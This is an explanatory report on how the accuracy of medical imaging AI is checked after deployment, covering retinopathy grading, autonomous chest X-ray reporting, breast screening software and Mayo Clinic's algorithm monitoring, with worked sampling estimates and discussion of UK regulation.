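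As a hypothetical example, suppose the exclusions removed 20 severe or proliferative cases, and ARDA had graded five of them too low. Its sensitivity would fall from 97.0% to 94.2%. If two of the five received no referral, the missed-referral rate would rise from zero to 1.2%. A programme could avoid the problem by asking a fourth expert to decide, or by reporting its results twice, with all disputed images counted first for the software and then against it.

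### Images too poor to grade

ARDA could not grade 20.9% of the images for retinopathy, while the ophthalmologists could not grade 13.1%. Brant and colleagues explain that they set the software to reject doubtful images so that its grades for the rest would be more accurate. ARDA rejected at least 351 images that the ophthalmologists could grade.

The main accuracy figures exclude ungradable images. Chen and Chen (2026), in *From validation to public health impact*, warn that this can make a screening programme look safer and more effective than it is. For ARDA, the exclusion probably distorts the false-alarm rate most, because an ungradable result leads to a referral. If nine in ten of the 351 rejected images showed no sight-threatening disease and each of those counted as a false alarm, specificity would fall from 94.9% to about 86%. In practice, some of these patients would avoid a referral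 because staff could take more photographs or widen the pupils and try again.

Images that the experts could not grade but the software passed as normal are a less visible danger, because without a reference reading they cannot count as errors. Experts also differ over which images are too poor to grade. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, an optometrist, an ophthalmologist and a retina specialist agreed on whether images were gradable in only 77% of 100 cases.

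ARDA could not grade 32.5% of images from patients over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger patients. With 947 rejected images, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Brant and colleagues suspect clouded eyes and small pupils, which were also the likely causes in London, but they had no photographs of the front of the eye to confirm this. Aravind's clinics could widen older patients' pupils before the first photograph instead of waiting for every photograph to fail.

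### One image per patient, and who did the scoring

Choosing one image per patient keeps the results independent, which the confidence intervals require. But Aravind refers a patient if either eye is abnormal, so accuracy for patients differs from accuracy for images. If ARDA missed disease in one eye but flagged it in the other, the patient would still be referred. Screening two eyes also gives each patient two chances of a false alarm. If false alarms occurred independently in each eye, a specificity of 94.9% for images would mean about 90% for patients.

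Most of the researchers on the study worked for Google, its sister company Verily, or Aravind. Random selection left them little room to pick images that favored the software, but they could still choose which images to exclude afterwards and which result to emphasize. The headline missed-referral rate of 0% applies only to severe and proliferative retinopathy. Outside experts could test those choices by re-grading the disputed images and a random selection of the rest.

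## Chest X-rays reported as normal without a radiologist

ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, issues finished reports stating that a chest X-ray shows no abnormality of any kind, and no radiologist looks at those images. In March 2022 it received a CE mark, which allows a manufacturer to sell a medical device in Europe. Oxipit describes it as the first fully autonomous imaging product to get one.

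### How ChestLink selects X-rays

ChestLink reports a chest X-ray itself only if it rates the image a "high-confidence normal". It leaves the rest to a radiologist, including many normal images. The tuberculosis programs described earlier also use a threshold, but they have only one disease to rule out. Oxipit estimates that ChestLink can take over 15% to 40% of a department's daily chest X-ray reporting.

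A hospital introduces ChestLink in three stages. The program first analyses up to a couple of years of the hospital's old X-rays, which shows how many it could have reported and where its results differ from the original reports. It then runs in the background while radiologists continue to report every image, and staff from Oxipit and the hospital examine each mismatch. Finally, it issues reports by itself, with periodic audits. Oxipit does not say how many images those audits cover.

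### ChestLink against radiologists' reports

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested the program on X-rays of 1,529 adults from four hospitals in the Copenhagen area. Two thoracic radiologists supplied the reference reading without seeing the program's results, and a third settled disagreements, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The researchers also scored the reports radiologists had written in ordinary practice, excluding 22 that were insufficient.

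| | ChestLink | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays recognized | 1,090 of 1,100 (99.1%) | 779 of 1,078 (72.3%) |
| Critically abnormal X-rays recognized | 616 of 617 (99.8%) | 558 of 597 (93.5%) |

ChestLink cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 28%. That was 7.8% of all the X-rays, and the share was 11.6% among outpatients.

The comparison makes ChestLink look better than it is. ChestLink achieved its sensitivity by passing 1,399 of the 1,529 images to a radiologist, and a program that passed on every image would have scored 100% without saving any work. Radiologists, by contrast, have to reach a conclusion about every image. They may also leave a harmless or long-known finding out of a report, so the 27.7% of abnormal X-rays their reports did not identify were probably not all missed disease.

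A normal report is also less reliable than a sensitivity of 99.1% suggests. ChestLink cleared 130 images, and ten of them were abnormal, a false omission rate of 7.7%. The rate is high because 72% of these patients had an abnormal X-ray. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, give counts for a different program at visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates, where 1.5% of X-rays were abnormal. Its sensitivity was lower, at 96.2%, but only 0.08% of the images it cleared were abnormal.

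### Whether the software's misses were more serious

Plesner's team then asked whether software and radiologists make equally serious mistakes. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes their second study, of 1,961 patients. This time the reference readers separated "remarkable" X-rays from "unremarkable" ones, which could show minor findings from a list fixed in advance. The team tested a commercial program whose manufacturer combined the program's scores for 85 findings into a single score from 0 to 1.

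In their reports, radiologists had missed 158 of the 1,231 remarkable X-rays, a sensitivity of 87.2%. The researchers set the software's threshold to match that sensitivity, so both missed the same number. A chest radiologist then graded how much each miss mattered, without knowing whether it came from the software or a report. The software's misses were more serious on average. Plesner attributes this to radiologists interpreting an image in light of the patient's clinical situation, which the software does not consider.

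No hospital would let the software report alone at 87.2% sensitivity, but at sensitivities of 98% and above, it missed fewer critical findings than the radiologists' reports did. The choice of threshold still matters within that range. At 99.9% sensitivity, the software would clear about 179 unremarkable X-rays and one remarkable one. At 98%, it would clear about 385 unremarkable X-rays, roughly twice as many, but also 25 remarkable ones. One patient whose X-ray the software cleared at 98%, but not at 99%, had a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist had referred this patient for a CT scan.

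A single sensitivity figure is a poor basis for replacing a radiologist, because software with the same sensitivity could still do more harm if its misses are more serious. The software therefore needs a higher sensitivity than radiologists, and a programme that re-reads its results has to record how serious each miss is.

### Hospitals that have tried it

Most hospitals that use such software still have a person read the images it clears. Oxipit's *Transforming Radiology Workflows* describes a trial of ChestLink on about 20,000 X-rays at Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands. The program could have reported 15–20% of them with a sensitivity of 99.9%, but the hospital has not moved to autonomous reporting. According to the case study, Dutch law and the European AI Act require a physician to validate the result first. A hospital may therefore be unable to use a product autonomously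 even if it has a CE mark that allows it to be sold as autonomous.

A clinic in Singapore began a pilot of another program, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, in January 2025. According to *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, doctors there can act on an X-ray that the software classifies as normal before a radiologist has seen it, and the radiologist's report follows by the next day. A wrong result can affect a patient for a few hours, but the clinic keeps a full record of disagreements.

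Two English hospital trusts used a similar arrangement with red dot, a program from Behold.ai. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) covers 4,654 X-rays that family doctors had requested over six weeks. The software reported 930 as normal, and a radiologist checked every one, 99.3% of them within 24 hours. The radiologists found abnormalities in 36 but judged none clinically significant. One radiologist did 84% of the checking, and all five authors had posts at Behold.ai.

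Moscow has gone furthest in letting software report chest X-rays as normal. Vasilev and colleagues, who work for the city's health department, describe a study there in which software classified 54.8% of 575,549 screening X-rays as normal and costs fell by 43.7%. Their figures show 290 missed abnormalities but no false alarms among more than 315,000 normal X-rays, which is hard to believe of any program. They had to reconstruct the counts for most of the studies they reviewed, which may explain this. Only two of the 11 studies were prospective, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low. They still conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use, which seems premature.

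### What disappears with the radiologist's report

As long as radiologists report every X-ray, a hospital can compare their reports with the software's results at almost no cost. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance for hospitals from the Royal College of Radiologists, relies heavily on such comparisons. It asks departments to track how often the software and people disagree, and to audit the software against a reference. Ideally the reference is pathology or the patient's eventual outcome, but otherwise it is a radiologist's report or later imaging.

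When software reports some chest X-rays as normal on its own, radiologists read only the images it passes to them. The hospital can count how many of those turn out to be normal, but it has no second reading to check the cleared images against. If the software began to miss more abnormalities, the change would look like a welcome reduction in workload.

The random re-reading that Nash and colleagues propose would restore the comparison for some of the cleared images. Their workflow would also let the treating doctor ask for a radiologist's opinion on any cleared image, which could protect individual patients. But doctors would mostly query results that worried them, so their requests would be a targeted sample.

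### How many cleared images to re-read

In the 2023 study, one of the 130 images that ChestLink cleared was critically abnormal. If that were the true rate, experts would need to re-read about 390 cleared images to have a 95% chance of including at least one critical miss. The study's X-rays came from four hospitals in a single month, January 2020, so at that pace experts would have to re-read every cleared image for three months.

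A rate based on one case is extremely uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 0.02% (about one in 5,100) to 4.2% (one in 24). A 95% chance of seeing a critical miss would require 70 re-reads at the upper end of that interval and more than 15,000 at the lower end.

AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* covers a larger study from Birmingham that compared ChestLink with 82,761 existing clinical reports. Its results narrow the range. The table lists it with the two studies already described.

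| | Copenhagen | Birmingham | Two English trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | ChestLink | ChestLink | red dot |
| Images cleared | 130 | 9,821 | 930 |
| Reference | Panel of thoracic radiologists | Routine clinical reports | One radiologist per image |
| Cleared but abnormal | 10 (7.7%) | 426 (4.3%) | 36 (3.9%) |
| Serious misses | 1 (0.77%) | 15 (0.15%) | 0 |
| 95% interval for serious misses | 0.02–4.2% | 0.09–0.25% | Up to 0.32% |
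| Re-reads for a 95% chance of finding one | 388 | About 1,960 | 930 or more |

The Birmingham rate is probably the best starting point, but it may be too low because the study counted an image as correctly cleared if ChestLink and the original report both missed a tumour. The studies also defined a serious miss differently, as the Copenhagen study counted critical abnormalities and the others counted clinically significant ones.

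At Birmingham's rate, a sample of 390 would contain no serious misses about 55% of the time. A larger sample would take more of the time that the software saves. The Leiden hospital takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, so ChestLink might clear 4,000. Radiologists there spend three to four minutes on each X-ray, which means the software would save 200 to 267 hours a year. Re-reading 390 cleared images would take 20 to 26 of those hours, and re-reading 1,960 would take about half of them.

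Even then, the hospital would have only a 95% chance of seeing at least one serious miss, and one miss would be little evidence of whether the rate had changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate from 0.15% to 0.3%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, radiologists would need to re-read about 6,000 cleared images and raise the alarm at 15 or more serious misses. Leiden would clear fewer images than that in a year, so a hospital of its size could not reliably detect a doubling within a year, even if its radiologists re-read every cleared image.

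All these figures assume that the re-reader recognizes every serious miss. In Copenhagen, routine reports missed 6.5% of critical abnormalities, and the ones the software misses may be harder to see than most. If a re-reader caught only half of the software's serious misses, the figure of 388 images would rise to about 780.

Hospitals using the same software could pool their samples. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) calls for a single national monitoring system in which clinicians flag errors and local departments receive quick warnings. Flagged errors alone would not give an error rate, but the system could also collect re-reads of randomly chosen X-rays. If 20 hospitals each contributed 300 re-reads a year, the total would be 6,000, and each hospital would need 15 to 20 radiologist hours. A fault at one hospital could still go unnoticed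 in the pooled results, as it could among Aravind's 45 sites.

### What counts as normal

The programme has to define a normal X-ray before anyone can count misses, and Nash and colleagues point out that no standard definition exists. In 2023, Plesner and colleagues used a strict definition that counted any chronic change or unusual anatomy as abnormal, however harmless, so some of ChestLink's ten misses may have been trivial. Their 2024 study counted X-rays with minor findings as normal, and Plesner estimated that software could then report more than 20% of all chest X-rays. The two studies differed in other ways, but the looser definition must account for some of the increase from 7.8%.

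Smith and colleagues show more directly how the definition affects the results. Hospital clinicians told them that many of the 36 discrepancies, such as old rib fractures, small scars and slightly imperfect images, would not matter in practice. A definition closer to ordinary reporting reduced the discrepancies to 22 and the false omission rate from 3.9% to 2.4%, with the same software and the same X-rays. If re-readers relaxed their standards from one year to the next without saying so, a monitoring programme could report an improvement of this size when the software had not changed.

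Nash and colleagues want professional bodies or regulators to agree on a definition of "normal" before hospitals start autonomous reporting, and they want manufacturers to disclose the definition they used. Agreeing on one will be difficult because what is normal depends partly on the patient. An X-ray that is unremarkable for an elderly person with chronic lung disease could be worrying in a healthy 25-year-old. After an operation, a radiologist also has to distinguish expected changes from urgent ones.

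Poor images need their own category, because counting them as correct would hide a risk and grouping them with missed tumours would exaggerate it. Nine of the 36 discrepancies were images too poor to read with certainty, including three that cut off the top of a lung. Software that clears such an image may have missed nothing visible, but disease could lie outside the picture. The remedy is also different, and is usually to repeat the X-ray.

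### Grading how serious a miss is

Smith and colleagues defined clinically significant findings with a list that includes masses, nodules, and air or fluid around the lung. A list is quick to apply but can leave findings out. One of the X-rays that the software wrongly cleared showed atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, which is not on the list. A reader who relied on the list alone would not count the collapse as significant, whatever its cause.

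The 2024 Danish study graded each miss by what a radiologist would do about it:

- Clinically insignificant: mention the finding in the report but expect no action.
- Clinically significant: mention it and expect the treating doctor to act.
- Critical: telephone the doctor at once, check whether somebody has already dealt with the finding, or state that the patient needs follow-up imaging.

This scale is closer to measuring patient harm, so a monitoring programme should probably prefer it. The same finding can be critical in one patient and unimportant in another whose doctor already knows about it. After the 2023 study, Plesner said the team had found no X-ray on which ChestLink made a major mistake, although it cleared one image in the critical category. A programme evidently needs to assess the label on an image separately from the consequences of missing the abnormality.

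The Danish grader had access to earlier X-rays and did not know who had made each miss. Both were good precautions, but only one person did the grading. There were 15 serious misses among 9,821 cleared images, so reclassifying five cases would change the rate of serious misses by a third. A second grader would be worth the little extra time.

Less serious misses are common enough to measure in a modest sample. At Birmingham's overall rate, 390 re-reads would find about 17 abnormal images of any kind, giving an estimated rate between roughly 2.5% and 7%. A sharp rise in this rate would be a good reason to re-read more images. However, the overall rate could not replace a count of serious misses, because software might become worse at recognizing tumours while handling old rib fractures as before.

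### Normal images for radiologists

Re-reading cleared images could also help radiologists. Nash and colleagues worry that people who see mostly abnormal X-rays will lose their sense of what normal looks like, and may start to call healthy patients abnormal. The remaining work would also be more tiring, with fewer easy images. They suggest keeping some normal X-rays on radiologists' worklists, possibly by random allocation.

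This matters more when the software clears more images. In Copenhagen, normal X-rays would have fallen only from 28% to 22% of the radiologists' work. If the Moscow counts are right, radiologists there would see normal images only in the sample.

A hospital could check the software and keep its radiologists in practice by adding a random selection of cleared images to the ordinary worklist without identifying them. The radiologists would report these images like any others, so they would not read them with unusual care. The hospital would have to hide the software's result on every image, or the radiologists could tell which ones had been added. They would then lose any help that the software's markings give them on abnormal images.

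Nash and colleagues also suggest that trainees give second reports on images the software has classified as normal. This would be useful teaching, since trainees have to learn to recognize a normal X-ray. However, a trainee's opinion is a weak reference reading, so an experienced radiologist would need to check at least some of the images that the trainee also reported as normal.

### The law in the United Kingdom

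British hospitals cannot yet let AI report X-rays autonomously. Under the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, known as IR(ME)R, every X-ray needs a referrer, a practitioner who justifies the exposure, and an operator. Nash and colleagues explain that a human operator must sign the final report. The report must also cover what the result means for the patient. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, and software that analyses only the image would not recommend one.

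Amendments that took effect in Great Britain in October 2024 extended the legal definition of equipment to include software that helps an operator interpret images. The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* says that such software may support the evaluation of an image but "cannot be used autonomously". The guidance is not binding, and only a court could definitively interpret the regulations. But the Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R* (2026), written with other professional bodies and published in August, repeats the restriction. It adds that an exposure nobody has clinically evaluated is not justified.

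Nash and colleagues say that data protection law gives patients a right to opt out of significant decisions made solely by automated processing, so a hospital would need a way to send the X-rays of patients who opt out to a radiologist. Liability is also unsettled. Manufacturers usually make the health professional responsible for decisions based on their software, which makes little sense when no professional has seen the image.

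The rules may change, as the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has set up a National Commission whose recommendations on regulating AI in healthcare are due in 2026. The Society of Radiographers' *10 key findings from report on regulation of AI in healthcare* suggests caution, since the findings include keeping human oversight and human responsibility for clinical judgement.

Re-reading a random sample of cleared images would not satisfy the present law, which requires an evaluation of every exposure. For now, that requirement means British hospitals can gather evidence at little extra cost. They can run the software in the background while radiologists report every X-ray, then compare the results for all the images the software would have cleared. Several hospitals together could collect the 6,000 comparisons within months. Experts would need to re-read only the disagreements and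 some of the images that both the software and the radiologist called normal.

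## Breast screening: equipment changes and cancers found later

In north-east Scotland, a software upgrade on mammography machines roughly tripled the share of women that an AI program would have recalled for more tests, even though the program had not changed. The increase was visible in a monthly count of the women it flagged, so no expert had to re-read images to find it.

The British screening programme invites women aged 50 to 71 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. Two people read the images, and the programme recalls women whose mammograms look suspicious. In an evaluation published in 2023, Mia, a program from the company Kheiron, analysed mammograms from 55,916 women whom NHS Grampian had screened between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1. At the manufacturer's preset threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women,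 whereas the service had recalled 5.0%.

Kheiron then calculated a higher threshold for Grampian's machines, which exposed a second problem. Mia's recall rate rose sharply on four of the five machines, each at a different date, and the image files showed that each rise coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia would have recalled between 8.3% and 13.2% of women each month before the upgrade, and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards. The first human reader's monthly rate changed little, from 3.8–6.9% to 2.5–7.9%.

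With a separate threshold for each software version, Mia's recall rate fell to 13.0%. Among women whose images Kheiron had not used to set these thresholds, Mia flagged 277 of the 303 cancers detected at screening, compared with 298 at the preset threshold.

*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same episode. It puts the increase at about fourfold, though the monthly figures fit threefold better, and says that the upgrade changed image sharpness in a way that was barely visible. The audit covered 498 British machines of seven models, with each model running between two and seven versions of the image-capture software. It suggests that other services could have the same problem.

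### Why counting recalls was faster

Among 100 women, Mia would have flagged about 11 before the upgrade and about 31 after it, taking the middle of each monthly range. An alarm set at 21 flags per 100 women would have gone off by mistake about 0.3% of the time and caught the change about 99% of the time. Each of the four upgraded machines screened about 90 women a week, so a service could have noticed the change within a fortnight.

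If experts had re-read a random 5% of one machine's images, they would have needed more than five months to collect 100. They would have confirmed that most of the extra women flagged were healthy, which was already likely because the number of women with cancer would not have tripled in a week. A sample drawn only from the images that Mia passed as normal might never have revealed the upgrade, because higher scores move borderline images out of that group and the remaining images would have looked slightly safer than before.

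Google's breast-screening software had a similar problem in London. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran it in the background at 12 sites belonging to two screening services. After about two weeks it was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers wanted the software to stay within two percentage points of the first reader, so they changed the threshold. The rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, but the second was still well outside the two-point target.

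The original threshold was set using images from around 2016, and newer machines were probably part of the problem. In the older data, the software recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor.

Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate because they did not yet know which women would develop cancer. It works well as an alarm but gives very little information about missed disease. Suppose five women in 1,000 have a detectable cancer and the software's sensitivity halves, from 90% to 45%. The share of women it flags falls by only about 0.2 percentage points, far too little to stand out from the large weekly swings the researchers saw in London. Adjusting the threshold until the recall rate looks right can also hide a loss of sensitivity.

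### Cancers that appear between screens

An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear screening result and the woman's next screen. Some interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram, but the readers missed them. Others were hidden by dense tissue or grew after the screen. Radiologists try to tell these apart by reviewing the earlier images.

Most interval cancers show no visible abnormality on the earlier screening mammogram, even in hindsight. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 119 Swiss cases and found no visible abnormality in 82 (68.9%) and potential misses in the other 37. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* classes 12.9% of the interval cancers in a British group as missed, compared with about 20% in the national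 programme. Definitions of a missed cancer vary, and many cases fall between clearly missed and truly negative. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a study of 46 cancers in women screened with three-dimensional mammography, radiologists judged 17% to be clear misses and 41% to be truly negative, while the remaining 42% had faint signs.

Sampled re-reading would therefore miss most interval cancers, just as it misses tuberculosis that does not yet show on a chest X-ray. The visible cases may also be harder to spot than they were in the reviews, because the reviewers knew that every woman had cancer.

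Software can sometimes flag cancers that people cannot see. In Grampian, Mia flagged 15 of 56 interval cancers in which the reviewers saw no lesion on the earlier mammogram. At its general recall rate of 13%, it would have flagged about seven by chance. Google's software flagged 25% of interval cancers in the older British data, but it marked the exact site of the cancer in only 58% of the ones it flagged, so it may have flagged some of them by chance.

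Measured sensitivity depends heavily on which cancers the reference includes. When Kelly and colleagues counted only cancers that the programme had found at screening, Google's software had a sensitivity of 91.3%. When they followed women for 39 months and added interval cancers and those found at the next screen, the software's sensitivity fell to 54.1%, and the first human reader's was 43.7%. Many of the added cancers were probably undetectable at the first screen, so the lower figures understate the share of visible cancers that the software and the reader found. However, a reference limited to cancers that readers found leaves out any that they all missed.

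The main drawback of relying on interval cancers is how long they take to appear. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports 18 of them in women with previous breast surgery or biopsy markers, diagnosed a median of 239 days after the clear screen. Britain screens women every three years, so a full count there takes far longer. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested a later version of Mia in Grampian on 10,889 women screened between February and October 2023. They still had no three-year count when they published in March 2026.

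*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes regular updates, so an interval cancer may be evidence about a version that the programme no longer uses. De Vries and colleagues paused all changes to the mammography machines during their study because of the earlier trouble with the upgrade. A permanent service could hardly do that for three years.

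Counting interval cancers also depends on good records. Kelly and colleagues found that local databases could be incomplete and had to add known cases to match the rates in a national system. In the earlier Grampian evaluation, reviewers had not yet classified 70 of 156 interval cancers because the pandemic had delayed their work.

### The Swedish trial

MASAI, the largest randomized trial of AI in breast screening, used interval cancers as its main measure of safety. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women at four Swedish sites to screening with AI support or to ordinary reading by two radiologists.

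At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that the software sent low-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk examinations to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. An interim analysis had found that this cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

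| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer presents the 12% difference in interval cancers as a reduction due to AI, but the trial does not establish that. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the ratio between the groups as 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI support might have lowered the rate by a third or raised it by almost a fifth. The researchers had decided beforehand that they would accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result just met their standard for being no worse.

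The evidence for a gain in detection is firmer, though the gain is a little harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Perhaps many of the extra cancers would have been found at the next screen, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes a favourable view because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

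The trial's evidence for safety comes from the women's later outcomes, not from re-reading a sample of the single-read mammograms. This makes the evidence more convincing, because a cancer that every reader missed could still be counted, but it also took longer to collect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which compared detection (6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000) and recall rates (2.2% and 2.0%). ecancer dates that analysis to 2023, while the comparison of interval cancers took until 2026.

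Few services could monitor themselves with the same precision. A service that screened 53,000 women a year and had the same rate of interval cancers as the Swedish control group would expect about 93 of them, but chance alone could produce anything from about 75 to 113, so a real increase of 15% could easily go unnoticed. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, calls for continuous monitoring wherever services introduce AI, because its effects may differ between programmes and over time.

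### Mammograms that nobody reads

More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so leaving the lowest-risk images unread would save a great deal of work. In the Capital Region of Denmark, radiologists still read every mammogram, but since November 2021 software has chosen whether one or two of them read each one, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*.

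A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested an AI strategy that went further. Software called Transpara classed about two-thirds of examinations as low-risk, and these counted as normal without a radiologist reading them. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports results for 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. It also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%.

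The researchers applied both strategies to the women's examinations, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. Radiologists therefore also read the low-risk images as part of ordinary double reading. This was a much stronger safeguard than re-reading a sample, but a service that adopted the AI strategy to save time would lose it. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and the other researchers say that such a service would need automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software. They give no sampling fraction in that statement.

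To see what a 5% sample could add, suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year and double reading would find cancer in 500 of them (five per 1,000). *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* can be used to estimate the share of those cancers that would go unread. In that study, software scored 13,896 examinations from 1 to 10. It gave scores of 1 to 7 to 73% of the examinations without cancer, but to only 26 of the 949 cancers found at screening (2.7%).

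If the programme left scores of 1 to 7 unread, about 73,000 women would have no human reader, and about 14 of them would have a cancer that double reading would have found. A 5% sample would contain 3,650 images and, on average, 0.7 of those cancers. It would contain none in nearly half of all years. De Vries and colleagues give an average reading time of 59 seconds per image, so one expert would spend about 60 hours on the sample.

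By the rule of three, finding no cancers in 3,650 re-reads is still compatible with up to 60 missed cancers among the unread women, or 12% of the 500.

The unread group would also contain cancers that double reading would have missed. In the Norwegian data, 109 of 305 interval cancers had scores of 1 to 7. At the rate in the Swedish control group, the programme would have about 176 interval cancers even with double reading. With the Norwegian share, about 63 of them would be in the unread group, and the sample would include about three of those. Radiologists in Norway had already passed such images as normal, so an expert would probably pass most of them too.

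### Comparing the three kinds of evidence

Suppose a software fault triples the number of readable cancers in the unread group, from 14 to 42. The table compares how well each kind of evidence would reveal this within one year's screening, if false alarms occur in no more than about 5% of years and the experts recognize every readable cancer in their sample.

| | Share of women flagged | 5% random re-reading | Interval cancers |
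|---|---|---|---|
| When the evidence arrives | Days or weeks | Up to a year | Two to three years after the screen |
| Expert time | Almost none | About 60 hours | Review of about 200 earlier mammograms |
| Chance of noticing the fault | Almost none | About 35% | About 60% at best |
| Main blind spot | Missed cancers that barely alter the total | Rare misses, and cancers that experts cannot see | Recent failures, and cancers missing from the records |

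The fault would reduce the number of women flagged by only 28 out of about 27,000. Re-readers would see an average of two cancers instead of 0.7, so an alarm set at three or more would usually not go off. Interval cancers would rise from about 190 to 218 if all the missed cancers were found before the next screen. Some would not be, so the chance of noticing the rise is lower than 60%.

None of these is a strong check on rare missed cancers in a single year. Several years of interval cancers, or figures from several programmes, would be much better, provided analysts kept the software versions separate. Each machine's recall rate is still worth calculating every week. Mackenzie and colleagues read the software versions from the image files, so a programme could record an upgrade automatically and compare the rates before and after it. Statistical methods that detect changes in the images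 might give an even earlier warning.

A random sample is more useful for detecting common faults that an expert can recognize whether or not the woman has cancer, such as poor positioning or blurring. If the share of inadequate images in the example doubled from 2% to 4%, re-readers would expect to find 146 instead of 73. The recall rate and interval cancers would not identify the cause as directly.

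As with cervical smears, targeted review finds more individual cases for the time spent. In the 2023 Grampian study, people looked again at 1,345 mammograms that Mia had flagged but double reading had not recalled. They recalled 55 women, and 11 had cancer. The recorded times suggest that two or three reviewers each spent about an hour per cancer found. Random re-reading in the example would take nearly 90 hours per cancer. This comparison overstates the advantage of targeted review, because the study used Mia to find cancers that people had missed, and Mia could not be used to find its own misses. A second program from another manufacturer might be able to select some of the unread mammograms for an expert to read, if the two programs did not tend to miss the same cancers.

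## Hospital radiology departments: choosing which cases to review

A large hospital may run more than a dozen AI programs, while a screening programme usually has only one or two to check. Some of the hospital's programs run thousands of times a week and others only a handful. Experts don't have time to re-read a useful random sample from each, so radiology departments use quicker checks to find the results that seem most likely to be wrong, and review those cases.

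### Mayo Clinic's 17 algorithms

Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has released 17 of its own imaging algorithms into its radiology practice. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team that built the algorithms checks on them. Most outline organs or blood vessels, and the others clean up or combine images. Together they run about 10,400 times a week, and one that measures body composition on CT scans accounts for 78% of the runs.

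None of the 17 algorithms works autonomously. For four, imaging specialists correct the outlines before a clinician sees them. For another four, radiologists click to accept a result, reject it or send it for rework. Staff look at the output of the other nine but don't record a formal verdict. Anyone who notices an error can file a ticket, which the IT department investigates.

Mayo began systematic monitoring in spring 2024. Every day, IT staff receive automatic alerts about crashes and memory problems. Every week, the team checks how often each algorithm ran and failed, and whether the scanners, scan settings or patients have changed. Once a year, it reviews all the evidence on each algorithm and asks users for their opinions.

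Most of the problems Cook and colleagues report were breakdowns in delivery. Weekly runs of an algorithm that maps nerve fibres in the brain fell to zero because the description attached to the scans had changed and the routing system no longer recognized them. A prostate algorithm stopped after a change in the hospital's computer systems, and Mayo retired it because another model could do the job. A sudden rise in verdicts on body composition came from one new user who was clicking the wrong results.

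Failures in an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck took longer to diagnose. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5%, and each ticket seemed to involve a different problem. At the annual review, the team compared failed scans with successful ones and traced the failures to large images with thin slices, many of them from new photon-counting CT scanners. The team stopped sending such images to the algorithm while developing a new model.

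Cook and colleagues found that specialists took a median of 44 minutes to produce the outlines when the artery algorithm failed, compared with 19 minutes when it worked. At 159 runs a week, a 5% failure rate would take up a little over three extra hours of specialists' time each week. The paper does not report how much money or staff time the monitoring itself takes.

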